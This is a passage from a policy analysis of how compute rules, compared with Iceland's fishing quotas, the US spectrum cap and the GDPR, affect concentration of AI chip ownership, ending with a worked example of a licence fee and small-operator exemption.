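Iceland limits any one company to 12% of the fishing quota in its main system and 5% in a separate system for boats under 15 metres. If no company got around the 12% limit, at least nine would have to share the main system. The limit does restrain the largest companies. In January 2023 Brim, a Reykjavik company, held 11.34%, according to the Directorate of Fisheries' *Combined catch share* (2023). Byrne finds that such limits increasingly hold back further consolidation, although quota holdings for several species have already reached levels associated with market power.

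The ceiling also has a loophole. If a company owns less than half of another, the second company's quota does not count towards the first one's limit. A company with 12% of the quota could therefore own 49% of another with 12% and influence nearly a quarter of the catch. Matís describes clusters of large companies linked in this way. A 2025 draft bill would have combined companies' quotas when one held a stake of 20% or more in the other, but it drew heavy criticism and has not advanced.

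Even so, Icelandic fishing is much less concentrated than AI compute. The five largest holders received about 35% of the quota for 2025–2026, according to Icelandic Times' *Four Hundred Thousand Million*, and the fifth had 4.18%. On these figures the ten largest could hold at most 56%, so Matís must count a little differently. Even if all the remaining quota belonged to companies as large as the fifth, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) would be about 530. The five hyperscalers alone contribute about 1,160 to the index for AI compute. Google's quarter of the world's AI compute is more than double the share Iceland's ceiling would allow.

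### The US spectrum cap

Mobile carriers need licences to use radio frequencies, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues these licences market by market. Before its first licence auctions in the 1990s, the FCC capped the spectrum one carrier could hold at 45 megahertz (MHz), counting all parties under common control together (FCC, 1999). The cap's stated purpose was "to avoid excessive concentration of licenses", according to the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review*.

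A cap on each carrier's spectrum guarantees a minimum number of holders as long as the total is fixed. With a 45 MHz cap, it takes at least four carriers to hold all the licenses in a 180 MHz market. The cap applied to every carrier but restrained only the largest. Nobel (2001) reported in *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap* that Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream were all at or near 45 MHz in several markets.

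In November 2001 the commission voted 3 to 1 to raise the cap to 55 MHz immediately and abolish it in January 2003. The majority thought the market was generally competitive and that the commission could judge mergers case by case. The Los Angeles Times' *FCC Gets Rid of Limits on Mobile Airwaves* (2001) predicted that the decision would lead to more consolidation. The dissenting commissioner, Michael Copps, said the decision was, for some, "more about corporate mergers than it is about anything else", according to Internet News' *FCC Puts an End To Wireless Caps*.

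The mergers came quickly. GAO's *Enhanced Data Collection Could Help FCC Better Monitor Competition* (2010), a report by Congress's audit office, lists the main ones:

- Cingular bought AT&T's wireless business in 2004.
- Sprint bought Nextel in 2005.
- AT&T bought Dobson in 2007 and Centennial in 2009.
- T-Mobile bought SunCom in 2008.
- Verizon bought Alltel in 2008.

The average concentration of local mobile markets, measured by HHI and weighted by population, rose 32%, from 2,151 in December 2003 to 2,848 in 2008. By 2009 four national carriers had more than 90% of subscribers. The share of carriers outside the seven largest had fallen from just over 10% in 2006 to 3.6%.

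### How much of that the repeal caused

Repealing the spectrum cap removed an obstacle to the 2004 merger. AT&T Wireless already had 45 MHz in several markets, so any buyer that also held much spectrum there would have had to give some up to stay within the cap. The repeal explains purchases of small rural carriers much less convincingly, because those carriers often held too little spectrum to push a buyer over the limit.

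The HHI series starts almost a year after the cap ended, so it cannot show whether concentration was already rising. Concentration also rose for other reasons. Large carriers had lower costs per customer and exclusive deals for popular handsets. Small carriers often had to rent the lines to their towers from telephone companies such as AT&T and Verizon, which also owned wireless businesses. The share of Americans with a mobile subscription rose from 38% in 2000 to 91% in 2009, so by then carriers had to win customers from each other. The commission also abolished a separate rule against owning both cellular licences in a rural market, according to RCR Wireless.

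In 2001, two professors commissioned by Verizon argued that the cap did not determine how many carriers a market had, because some carriers used all 45 MHz and others managed with less (eWeek, *Tipping the FCCs Cap*). Verizon had an interest in this conclusion, but the argument suggests a way to test whether repeal caused the consolidation. If it did, concentration should have risen most in markets where a carrier had been at the limit. GAO's national averages cannot show whether this happened.

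Mobile services cost about half as much in 2009 as in 1999 despite the higher concentration, but better technology could have lowered prices even faster in a less concentrated market. Small and regional carriers told GAO that they had trouble winning subscribers, getting the latest phones and paying for their networks.

Forcing a large carrier to give up licences did not necessarily help small ones either. When Verizon bought Alltel, regulators made it sell assets in 105 markets. Several small carriers asked the FCC for conditions that would give them a fair chance to buy the licences, but it refused. Many of the licences were going to a subsidiary of AT&T.

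### The GDPR and the companies behind websites

The GDPR limits what companies may do with the personal data of people in the EU and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Websites usually rely on outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics and other services, and many of these vendors collect personal data.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed 27,303 popular websites during 2018. Their software opened each homepage as if from France and recorded which vendors' internet addresses the browser contacted. They scanned the sites once in the two days before enforcement began on 25 May, then 13 more times by early December. They measured a vendor's market share as its share of all links between websites and vendors, regardless of what it charged.

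| | Just before 25 May | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| HHI, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising vendors per website | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| HHI, advertising vendors | 348 | 436 | 367 |

Websites cut their use of vendors by about 15% within a week, and concentration rose by 17%. The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), gives the same two figures. The HHI is low because most websites use many vendors at once, so its change is more informative than its level.

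Google's share of all links rose from 28.8% before enforcement to 31.9% a week later. Together with the average number of vendors per site, these shares imply that Google lost roughly 5% of its links, while all other vendors lost 18%. The share of websites that used Google Analytics fell from 78% to 72%. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Without Google and Facebook, the HHI would have fallen slightly.

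In this study, websites chose their vendors, and they may have thought large ones offered a better product or posed less legal risk. A small vendor could then lose customers even if it had complied perfectly. This differs from the usual explanation for such a shift, which is that small companies cannot afford the fixed cost of compliance. Johnson and colleagues also found little support for the theory that users consent more readily to companies they know, because concentration rose by the same 25 points among websites with a consent tool and those without one.

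The way the maximum fine was set may also have led some websites to cut more vendors. Websites with a small share of EU visitors cut about twice as many vendors as those with mostly EU visitors. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the maximum fine depended on worldwide revenue, so a website with few EU visitors risked a large fine for the little income they brought in.

### Whether the effect lasted

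By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its starting level, but advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before the deadline, measured on the same websites. Regulators imposed no fines on this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have restored vendors once they saw no one being punished. Vendor use had also been growing by about 6% a year before the GDPR, so part of the recovery may reflect that growth.

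The early figures are the most reliable. Websites outside the EU could not serve as a comparison group, because many of them changed their behaviour too. But three quarters of the cut in vendors happened within days of the deadline, and it is hard to think of another event that would explain it. The December figures are much more likely to include the effects of other changes in a fast-moving industry.

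*Before and after GDPR* (2021) found very little change in concentration among companies that track users of mobile apps. Between 2017 and 2020, their HHI rose from 1,120 to 1,150 when every app counted equally, and fell from 710 to 670 when popular apps counted for more. This makes a lasting effect across the whole tracking industry less likely, but it does not contradict Johnson and colleagues, since a rise that faded within months would not show in data three years apart.

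A review of earlier research, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), concludes that small and medium-sized firms are at a growing disadvantage. The review relies partly on Johnson and colleagues' 17% figure, so it is not independent confirmation.

The GDPR also created business for new companies. Fewer than 20 providers of consent tools existed before it, and newcomers such as Cookiebot and OneTrust soon weakened the early leader's position, according to *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024). Google entered this market in 2020 and was second worldwide by December 2023, with a 16.1% share.

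### How chips differ from fish and radio frequencies

An Icelandic fishing company with 5% of the quota can keep its 5%, because newcomers cannot create more quota. But a chip owner's share can shrink as others buy new chips. If the world's stock of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly sales do, and Google bought nothing, its share would fall from 25% to 10% within a year and to 4% within two. Past purchases therefore protect a chip owner's share much less than past catches protected a fishing company's, unless a rule also restricts new supply.

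Iceland's experience with fishing quotas is most relevant to rules such as tradable compute permits and the country quotas that the AI Diffusion Rule would have imposed. It suggests that permits could start out widely held and still end up mostly in a few hands, and that a cap on each company's share needs to count partial ownership in other permit holders.

The main benefit of consolidation in fishing applies poorly to computing. Iceland's extra boats were surplus because the government had already set the total catch, so removing them saved fuel and wages without reducing the catch. Removing a small laboratory's chips reduces the number of calculations performed, unless the chips were idle or someone else takes them over. Concentration can still have benefits in computing, as it does for large training runs.

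Spectrum is limited because two carriers cannot freely use the same frequency in the same place, so whatever one holds is unavailable to its rivals. One company's chip order leaves fewer chips for others only while factories cannot keep up with demand, as in 2026. The 45 MHz limit could also stay the same for years because the amount of licensed spectrum changed slowly, whereas a government would have to keep raising a fixed cap on chips. A cap on each holder's share, like Iceland's 12%, would not need such frequent revision.

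I think the GDPR evidence is the best guide to rules that impose duties instead of quotas, because it does not depend on a fixed total. Chip suppliers that have to check data centres under the November 2026 rule may react as websites did and favour large, familiar operators, even over small ones that meet every requirement. Data centres with only a few Chinese customers may be the quickest to drop them, because keeping them would risk future chip supplies for a small part of the data centres' income.

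Any such shift would probably be slower than the one in 2018. A website can remove a vendor by deleting a few lines of code and restore it as easily, while data centres and chip suppliers have contracts that last for months or years. If enforcement turns out to be weak, a small operator that has lost its supplier may not survive long enough to benefit.

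## What drives concentration across the cases

Rules that apply equally to everyone have widened access in some cases and narrowed it in others. The US spectrum cap restrained the largest mobile carriers, while the GDPR at first caused small website vendors to lose more business than Google did. We can therefore infer little about a rule's effect on concentration from the fact that it sets the same conditions for every holder.

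In the table, "measured" means someone recorded shares or allocations. "Inferred" means the direction follows from reported purchases, prices or licences. "Predicted" means the direction follows only from the rule's text and assumed costs.

| Case | What the rule limits | Whom it counts | Conditions | Who can adapt best | Likely effect on concentration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip limits on China, 2022–2025 | Speed of chips | Buyers with a Chinese parent | Uniform within China | Companies with old stock, cash or foreign data centres | Up within China | Inferred |
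| H200 licences for China, 2026 | Number and speed of chips | Each licensed buyer | Officials choose buyers | Large internet companies | Up within China | Inferred |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Chips per country | Importers, by ultimate parent | Same quota for each middle-group country; separate allowances for approved companies | Approved companies | Up in middle-group countries | Predicted |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Renting to Chinese companies; imports into five countries | Data centres and importers | Uniform for renting; by headquarters for imports | American buyers | Up in the five countries | Predicted |
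| EU training threshold | Nothing, but adds duties | Model developers | Uniform | Developers with large budgets | Slightly up near the threshold | Predicted |
| US state AI laws | Nothing, but add duties | Developers, with companies under common control | Uniform, apart from a small academic exemption | Developers with revenue up to $500 million, which owe little | Almost none | Predicted |
| Proposed cap, excess surrendered | Chips per company | Owners | Uniform | Owners already below the cap | Down | Predicted |
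| Proposed cap, old stock kept | New chips per company | Owners | Uniform | The largest existing owner | Up, if rivals would have outgrown the cap | Predicted |
| IndiaAI Mission | Subsidised chip rental | Users | Uniform entry, plus chosen model builders | Applicants with matching funds | Up among early recipients | Allocations measured, cause inferred |
| Icelandic fishing quotas | Total catch | Companies, ignoring minority stakes | Uniform and tradable | Companies with capital | Up over decades | Shares measured, cause inferred |
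| US spectrum cap | Spectrum per carrier | Carriers under common control | Uniform | Carriers below the cap | Down until repeal | Measured only after repeal |
| GDPR | Use of personal data | Companies that handle the data | Uniform | Large vendors | Up for some months | Measured |

Nine of the twelve rows point towards more concentration, but they are not a fair sample of rules, because researchers and lawyers are more likely to study a rule that someone already suspects of favouring large companies. The best evidence comes from the GDPR, where the overall effect on concentration had disappeared by the end of the year.

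### Which factors matter most

One way to rank the factors is by how much each could widen the gap between large and small holders of computing power. The cases use different units, and their costs are often assumed rather than measured, so neighbouring factors could easily switch order.

1. Official discretion can create the largest gaps. An approved company under the Diffusion Rule could have owned about 25 times as many chips as each rival, and India's choice of Sarvam gave one start-up 93% of the early chips.
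2. Initial holdings, including money, determine who can take advantage of almost any rule. If a government fills half of every order, a company that places 90% of the orders still gets 90% of the chips.
3. Grandfathering protects those holdings. It matters most when the rule also stops newcomers from catching up, and less as old chips wear out.
4. A shared quota lets one early contract take most of the supply, but it has no effect until buyers reach the limit.
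5. Waiting time and uncertainty hurt companies that depend on loans or on a few customers. In the Malaysian example, six months of interest cost seven times as much per chip as lawyers, customer checks and records.
6. Tradability works slowly. Iceland's fishing quotas took decades to concentrate.
7. The ability to relocate or rent can help either side. ByteDance can commission a foreign data centre, but a start-up can also rent chips that it could never buy.
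8. Fixed compliance costs have the smallest effect in most of these cases. Full compliance with the state laws would cost the smallest large developer perhaps 1.2% of its revenue.

Officials' discretion contributes most to concentration across the cases, but the gaps it creates don't come from wording the rules the same way for everyone. Among rules that name no favourites, the most important factor is how much computing power each party already held.

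Fixed costs rank low because AI chips are so expensive that legal fees are small by comparison, although fixed costs are the usual explanation for why regulation favours large companies. The main exceptions are the European threshold, where duties costing $10 million would exceed the price of the training run, and the Diffusion Rule's guarded and certified data centres, which a company had to pay for before officials would consider giving it a far larger allowance.

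Discretion can also hurt a large company, especially at short notice. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US government letter that required a licence before any foreign person could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in time, so it disabled the models for everyone. (The letter concerned models, not chips.)

The ranking omits engineering skill because no case isolates its effect, but skill can partly make up for a lack of chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek used export-compliant H800 chips for its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek's success does not show that most small laboratories could do the same.

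### What reverses the effect

An exemption for small holders can stop a rule from widening the gap, though it doesn't give anyone chips. The state laws use a revenue test for this, and IndiaAI approves small requests automatically. An exemption also has to cover the companies that small users depend on, and the Diffusion Rule's small-order limit was too low for a cloud company with many customers.

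A cap can narrow the gap if it binds the largest holder and makes it give up some of what it holds, or at least stops it from buying its rivals, as the spectrum cap did. Subsidiaries, partial ownership and trading can all undo such a cap. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) adds that market-based limits on AI must not cost smaller companies too much.

A government can also narrow the gap by dividing a limited supply equally instead of in proportion to orders. Charging per chip instead of per company removes the advantage that large holders get from spreading a fixed cost over more chips.

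### Advantages that need no regulation

Large companies would have advantages in computing power even if governments repealed every compute rule. Some of these advantages come from sharing chips among many customers. Suppose a company needs 10 chips on average, with a standard deviation of 5. To cover almost all of its busy periods, it might own 20 chips, two standard deviations above the average.

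A cloud company with 100 such customers needs 1,000 chips on average. If the customers' busy periods are independent, the standard deviation of their total demand is 5 × √100, or 50. The cloud company can therefore manage with 1,100 chips, whereas the customers would need 2,000 if each bought its own. The saving is smaller if everyone is busy at the same time. This concentration reduces waste, and the customers keep access as long as the cloud company's terms stay reasonable.

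Large companies also tend to borrow at lower interest rates. If a hyperscaler buys a $35,000 chip with a four-year loan at 5%, it pays about $9,900 a year. A small cloud company that borrows at 12% pays about $11,500. The difference over four years is about $6,600 a chip, far more than the $250 a chip that the Malaysian operator would spend on compliance. These interest rates are assumptions, but even a gap of two percentage points would cost more than $250 a chip.

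The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that these companies' wealth lets them survive short-term losses on AI. It describes CoreWeave as heavily indebted and almost entirely dependent on customers such as Microsoft, with which CoreWeave also competes. Such a company can grow quickly, but a single customer's decision could still harm it.

When chips are scarce, companies that order early have an advantage. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that high fixed costs favour companies that can pay for projects themselves or reserve capacity years ahead. More computing power then brings better models, more customers and more money for the next purchase. Marciniak does not estimate how strong this cycle is.

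Companies also have to secure electricity, which governments regulate too. Ireland has adopted a new policy on connecting data centres to the grid, and Ohio has tariffs that put more of the financial risk on large users, as Marciniak notes. A hyperscaler can look for power in several places at once and build wherever it becomes available, while a company with one planned site has to wait.

### Designing chips in-house

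Designing a chip costs a company about the same whether it makes ten thousand or a million. If the design costs $1 billion and each chip saves $5,000 compared with buying from Nvidia, the company has to use 200,000 chips to break even, and few companies need that many.

Google is the clearest case. Its TPUs make up roughly 19% of all AI compute, based on the shares in Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Excluding them lowers the five hyperscalers' share from 71% to about 64%. Without TPUs, Google would have bought other chips, so 64% is not an estimate of what the share would have been. But Google would have had to compete with everyone else for those chips.

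### What the Federal Trade Commission found about preferential supply

A cloud company may give better terms to an AI developer that it has invested in. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

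Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. In return, the developers promised to spend billions of dollars on their investors' cloud services, so part of the investment came back as revenue. Some partners also received discounts significantly larger than certain advertised ones. The staff did not study what other customers paid, so they could not tell whether other large buyers had privately negotiated similar prices. Microsoft had also built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI.

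Two internal cloud company documents are the most directly relevant to access. In one, a company complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips. In the other, from 2023, a company admitted that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short bursts and could not commit to long contracts. The FTC staff did not know whether this had since improved.

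These documents show unequal access, but not that the partnerships caused it. The public version of the first document does not name the large customers, so they may not have been the cloud company's partners. The staff suggested that a cloud company might limit supplies to its partner's competitors, but they did not find that any had done so or judge whether anyone had broken the law. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak objected to the part of the findings about possible future harms.

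Economists call it vertical foreclosure when a supplier restricts supplies to companies that compete with its own business. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) offers a formal model of foreclosure in AI markets, but it describes the economic literature on these markets as "nascent". The mechanism is therefore plausible, but researchers have done little to measure it.

The partnerships affect who uses chips more directly than who owns them, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power. But a developer's promise to spend billions also gives its cloud company a reason to buy more chips. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. A smaller cloud company that bought the same chips for one customer would have fewer ways to recover what it spent.

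### The rise from 63% to 71%

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share rose by eight points while few compute rules limited what they could buy in the United States. The rise alone is therefore not evidence that such rules cause concentration. Cheap capital, early orders and in-house chips could be enough to explain it.

Ordinary cloud computing is also concentrated. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, describes that market as unregulated, yet Amazon, Microsoft and Google have two-thirds of it. He attributes the lack of competition partly to private discounts and the cost of switching providers. He adds that the three providers' parent companies supply, compete with and invest in their own cloud customers.

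Copenhagen Economics' *Compute for Gen AI* (2025), which Amazon's cloud division commissioned, reaches a more favourable conclusion. It counts more than 100 providers of computing power for generative AI and finds that several newcomers have more than doubled their revenue in a year. It also reports that rental prices for some popular AI chips fell from a peak of $8 an hour in 2023 to less than $2 in 2024. (Prices for AI chips rose again in early 2026.)

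Newcomers can grow fast without reducing concentration. If the world's stock of AI compute grew 2.5-fold in a year, a company that only doubled its chips would lose a fifth of its share. Revenue is an imperfect measure of growth in compute, because a company whose prices are falling adds chips faster than revenue. The number of providers is even less informative, since a hundred small companies could enter the market without changing the hyperscalers' share by a full percentage point.

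Export controls may still have indirectly affected the five hyperscalers' 71% share. Suppose that without the controls, Chinese companies would have held 10% of the world's AI compute instead of just over 5%, with the same total number of chips. Everyone else's share would then have been smaller, with the hyperscalers at about 67%. This shows that a rule can raise a company's share without applying to its purchases at home. The estimate covers only the level of the hyperscalers' share, so it does not show that the controls caused the rise.

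### Comparing companies on either side of a threshold

To separate a rule's effect from these ordinary advantages, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the rule. If a rule applies only to companies above a certain size, they can compare companies just above and just below the threshold. The state laws, for example, impose their full duties on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Developers with revenue of $450 million and $550 million probably have similar access to capital, so if their computing power later grows at different rates, the duties might be the cause.

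Researchers would have to sort the companies by revenue before the legislature announced the rule, because some may later limit their revenue to stay below the threshold. They would also need many companies. Suppose growth in computing power varies between companies with a standard deviation of 60 percentage points a year. With ten companies on each side of the threshold, the standard error of the difference in average growth is 60 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 27 points. The duties would have to slow growth by more than about 54 points before researchers could confidently distinguish the effect from chance. With 100 companies on each side, a slowdown of about 17 points would be enough, but there are far too few frontier developers for a study of that size.

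IndiaAI's limit of 5,000 chip-hours for automatic approval might offer more cases. Researchers could compare how long applicants just below and just above the limit waited, and whether they finished their projects. However, applicants choose how much to request, and those who know about the limit will try to stay under it. They may also be the best at writing applications.

Technical change could also lead researchers to misjudge the effects of training thresholds. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that such thresholds are vulnerable if developers stop relying on ever larger initial training runs. A developer might then stay below a threshold because it had found a better use for its chips, even if compliance cost nothing.

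### Comparing countries before and after a rule

A comparison between countries works better for the November 2026 rule. Non-American buyers now need a licence to import advanced chips into Brazil, for example, but the rule added no such requirement for Chile. Suppose local operators' share of new chips falls from 30% to 20% in Brazil and from 30% to 26% in Chile. If we only compared Brazil before and after the rule, we would attribute the whole ten-point fall to the rule. Subtracting Chile's four-point fall, which presumably had other causes, gives an estimated effect of six points.

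This calculation is valid only if the two countries' shares would have followed similar trends without the rule. Researchers could check that by comparing the shares over several years before the rule. They could also compare local and American operators within each country, since the import licence applies only to the local ones.

The study would need the following data, starting at least two years before the rule:

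- each company's new chips per quarter, with its ultimate parent and the country of installation
- a list of holders drawn up before the rule and kept afterwards, including companies that later leave the market
- dates of orders, licence applications, refusals and deliveries
- who rents the chips, how many, and at what price
- each company's borrowing costs and access to electricity

New chips are a better measure than total stock because existing owners keep their chips, so a change in the total would take longer to appear.

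This test depends most on data about smaller owners, where current public data are weakest because Epoch AI has no complete breakdown of them. Its estimates are reasonable for following a large company over several years, but they cannot show whether a small operator in Brazil lost an order for 500 chips.

A rule can also change what companies disclose. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10 to 20% of China's AI computing performance. It suggests that US controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive, although its coverage stayed fairly steady. If small owners stopped announcing their systems after a rule but large ones continued, concentration would appear to rise even if nobody had lost any chips.

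Other influences could distort the comparison between Brazil and Chile. A new generation of chips, a change in interest rates or a power shortage might affect one country more than the other. Brazilian operators might build in Chile, which would lower the Chilean operators' share there and hide part of the rule's effect. The US government also did not choose the five countries at random, and places that attract diverted chips may have been growing unusually fast before the rule.

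For China, researchers would also have to separate the effects of US controls from those of Beijing's own limits on chip purchases. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. This is useful evidence about innovation, but it does not show who holds AI chips. A study of access would have to track which chips companies and universities could use, and include laboratories that stopped buying them.

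## How to judge and design compute rules with their effect on access in view

Comparing countries such as Brazil and Chile takes years, but officials have to set a rule's terms before such evidence exists. They can only forecast who will lose access to computing power, and they also have to decide how much that loss matters. People who agree on the forecast may still weigh the loss differently.

### Whether concentration counts against a rule

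A few large holders are easier to supervise than thousands of small ones. Heim and colleagues expect a small number of developers to keep producing the most capable models, as long as larger training runs pay off, and think governments can influence them through the computing power they use. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines an extreme case, in which Western countries merge their work on artificial general intelligence (AI that does most intellectual work as well as people) into one project. The merger would reduce racing between Western developers, but its effect on security is unclear, because a single project would have fewer systems to protect but might provoke more serious attacks.

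The best reply is that supervision depends on having few chip makers, however many companies buy from them. If Nvidia had to report every sale, a government could identify the first buyer of each chip whether there were five buyers or five thousand, although resale and renting would make later users harder to trace. A small group that holds the computing power also gains power over everyone else. Restricting a dangerous model lets a few private actors decide who may use it and who can prepare defences against it, as *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos* argues about Anthropic's Mythos. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western AI project would be bad because it would concentrate power, but finds the overall balance very unclear.

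Others consider concentrated compute harmful to competition, research and politics. Ramzanali argues in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that cloud companies with their own AI products could decide which of the companies that depend on them succeed. Concentration also makes mistakes more harmful. In October 2025, human errors caused outages at Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, and during Amazon's outage some people could not reach their bank accounts. *LLM Harms* (2025) puts Africa's share of the world's AI compute below 1% and reports that researchers there depend on sporadic educational credits. Panellists in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU), worried that people in a handful of boardrooms could determine the direction of AI worldwide.

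Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, give the most careful answer to the argument about competition. They think the largest cloud companies have so far helped competition in AI on balance by making it cheaper for small developers to start, and they want regulators to act only on specific, well-evidenced problems. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project but are not responsible for its conclusions. But the paper also reports that the largest cloud companies appear to win an even higher share of business from AI developers than from ordinary customers, and that competition authorities in some older digital markets concluded they had intervened too late.

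Concentrated ownership may also matter less if compute becomes cheap. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models two versions of an economy with increasing automation. If compute is one input among several, its owners' income from it falls almost to zero. If available compute sets a hard limit on output, that income rises by 36%, and chip owners have a lasting advantage in buying other scarce things. Rising rental prices in early 2026 suggest that compute was scarce then, but they don't show which version describes the long run.

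A third view is that a regulator owes companies only equal treatment. Meyers and Bourreau come close to this view when they assess competition "regardless of the identity of the market participants". They would help European companies by keeping markets open rather than by favouring them over foreign ones. This view is attractive because it gives companies no special status to lobby for.

The weakness of equal treatment as a standard is that it doesn't determine which equal rule a regulator should choose. A licence that costs every company $10 million and a charge of 0.4% of each company's spending on compute both treat companies alike. Meyers and Bourreau also want new competitors to have "fair commercial opportunities", which a flat $10 million cost could deny them.

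The US government defends its export rules by arguing that security can justify a loss of access. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted its January 2026 rule on H200 sales from an executive order on deregulation because the rule's main direct benefit was national security. The security argument is strong when the harm could be very large. Heim and colleagues likewise think that controls imposed in advance may be appropriate for harms too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards.

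Officials who defend a compute rule on security grounds still have to show what that particular rule prevents. Gupta and Reddie argue that US policy never defined the "weaponization" of AI, so officials could call any convenient threshold a security measure. Even a well-defined security gain does not justify every way of achieving it. If two versions of a rule reduce the risk equally and one leaves small laboratories with twice as much compute, there is no security reason to prefer the other.

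Concentration therefore seems best treated as a drawback that a large enough benefit can outweigh. Marciniak suggests judging how serious it is by the risk to people's rights, which is greatest when they need a service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and cannot effectively challenge them. A start-up that can move between three clouds with published terms is much safer than one that depends on a single approved data centre that can refuse it without explanation. Spreading compute widely also has risks, because governments may find powerful systems harder to monitor (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026).

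### Six steps before adopting a rule

The following assessment forces officials to estimate the loss of access before they decide whether it is worth accepting.

1. Define the holders and users. Officials should list everyone who owns chips and everyone who rents them, and group subsidiaries under their ultimate parent.
2. Project what each group would hold without the rule. The five hyperscalers' share was rising anyway, so the present distribution is a poor baseline.
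3. Estimate each group's burden, including staff, audits, interest during delays and higher rents, as a share of its spending on compute.
4. Recalculate each group's share with the rule in force, and count anyone who leaves the market as having zero.
5. Compare the lost access with the reduction in risk. The comparison should cover milder versions of the rule as well as no rule at all.
6. Set a review date, and state in advance what evidence would lead to a change.

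US practice falls far short of this. For the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected 100 more licence applications a year and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes each. That estimate covers filling in forms, but not the cost of the independent laboratory tests or of screening the buyers' own customers. As with the AI Diffusion Rule, the bureau did not analyse the effect on small companies.

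### A $10 million licence for four operators

Suppose a country has four data centre operators that spend $10 billion, $1 billion, $100 million and $20 million a year on compute. The government wants to require a licence that costs each of them $10 million a year. The fee would equal 0.1% of the largest operator's compute spending, 1% of the second's, 10% of the third's and 50% of the smallest's.

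Listing the users shows that the licence affects more than four companies. If the $1 billion operator rents all its chips to 200 start-ups and passes on the whole cost, each start-up pays $50,000 more a year, or 1% of the average rent. The increase would be hardest on the start-ups with the tightest budgets, although none of them needs a licence.

The projection can change the estimated burden considerably. If all four operators would double their spending next year without the rule, the same licence would take 25% of the smallest operator's budget and 5% of the $100 million operator's. Equal growth would leave their shares unchanged, so any change in shares would need another explanation, such as the licence. The rest of the example uses this year's spending.

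If the operators pay for the licence out of their compute budgets, the largest one's share of compute spending rises from 89.9% to 90.2%, while the smallest one's halves from 0.18% to 0.09%. The HHI rises by only 0.5%, from 8,169 to 8,210, and would rise by about 2% even if the two smallest operators closed.

Suppose the government exempts operators that spend less than $150 million. The licence still covers $11 billion of the $11.12 billion in total spending, or 98.9%, and the two smallest operators keep their whole budgets. If risk is proportional to spending, the exemption leaves very little of the risk uncovered.

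The government can also calculate how much the two small licences would have to reduce risk to justify their combined cost of $20 million a year. For an accident that would cause $1 billion of damage, they would have to lower the yearly probability by two percentage points. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of 0.02 percentage points would be enough. Someone who fears such disasters can therefore reasonably reject the exemption, but should explain why these two operators might cause one.

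### When a small operator carries the risk

A model that costs little to train can still be dangerous. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. At the earlier estimate of $88 million for 10<sup>26</sup> operations, that would cost less than $88,000. The smallest operator in the earlier example could afford more than 200 such runs a year. AlphaFold 2 is useful to medicine, but a model of that size could also help someone design a dangerous protein.

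Small operators can also build on larger models. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally, according to Ansari. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one. Military uses can require just as little compute. Gupta and Reddie describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training models to find radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers.

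Suppose the $20 million operator trains models on the genomes of dangerous viruses, and experts attribute 30% of the country's risk to it. A licence that covers 98.9% of spending would then cover at most 70% of the risk. Removing the exemption would close this gap, but it would cost the $100 million operator a tenth of its budget, even if that operator only predicts the weather.

A separate rule for the dangerous activity would be better. The government could require anyone who trains models on such genomes to store them securely and screen their users. If compliance costs $500,000 a year, that is 2.5% of the smallest operator's budget, and operators that don't do this work pay nothing. The rule would be hard to enforce because chips look much the same whether they are working on virus genomes or anything else. The regulator would depend on declarations, whistleblowers and checks on the data's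 suppliers.

The exemption also creates a new jump in cost at $150 million of compute spending, so an operator has no reason to spend more than that on compute until its budget exceeds about $160 million.

The review date depends on how fast operators grow. If spending doubles every year, the $100 million operator will pass $150 million in about seven months, and the smallest will pass it in just under three years. A first review after one year would be reasonable. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher whom Ansari quotes, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so the review should also check whether size is still a useful guide to danger.

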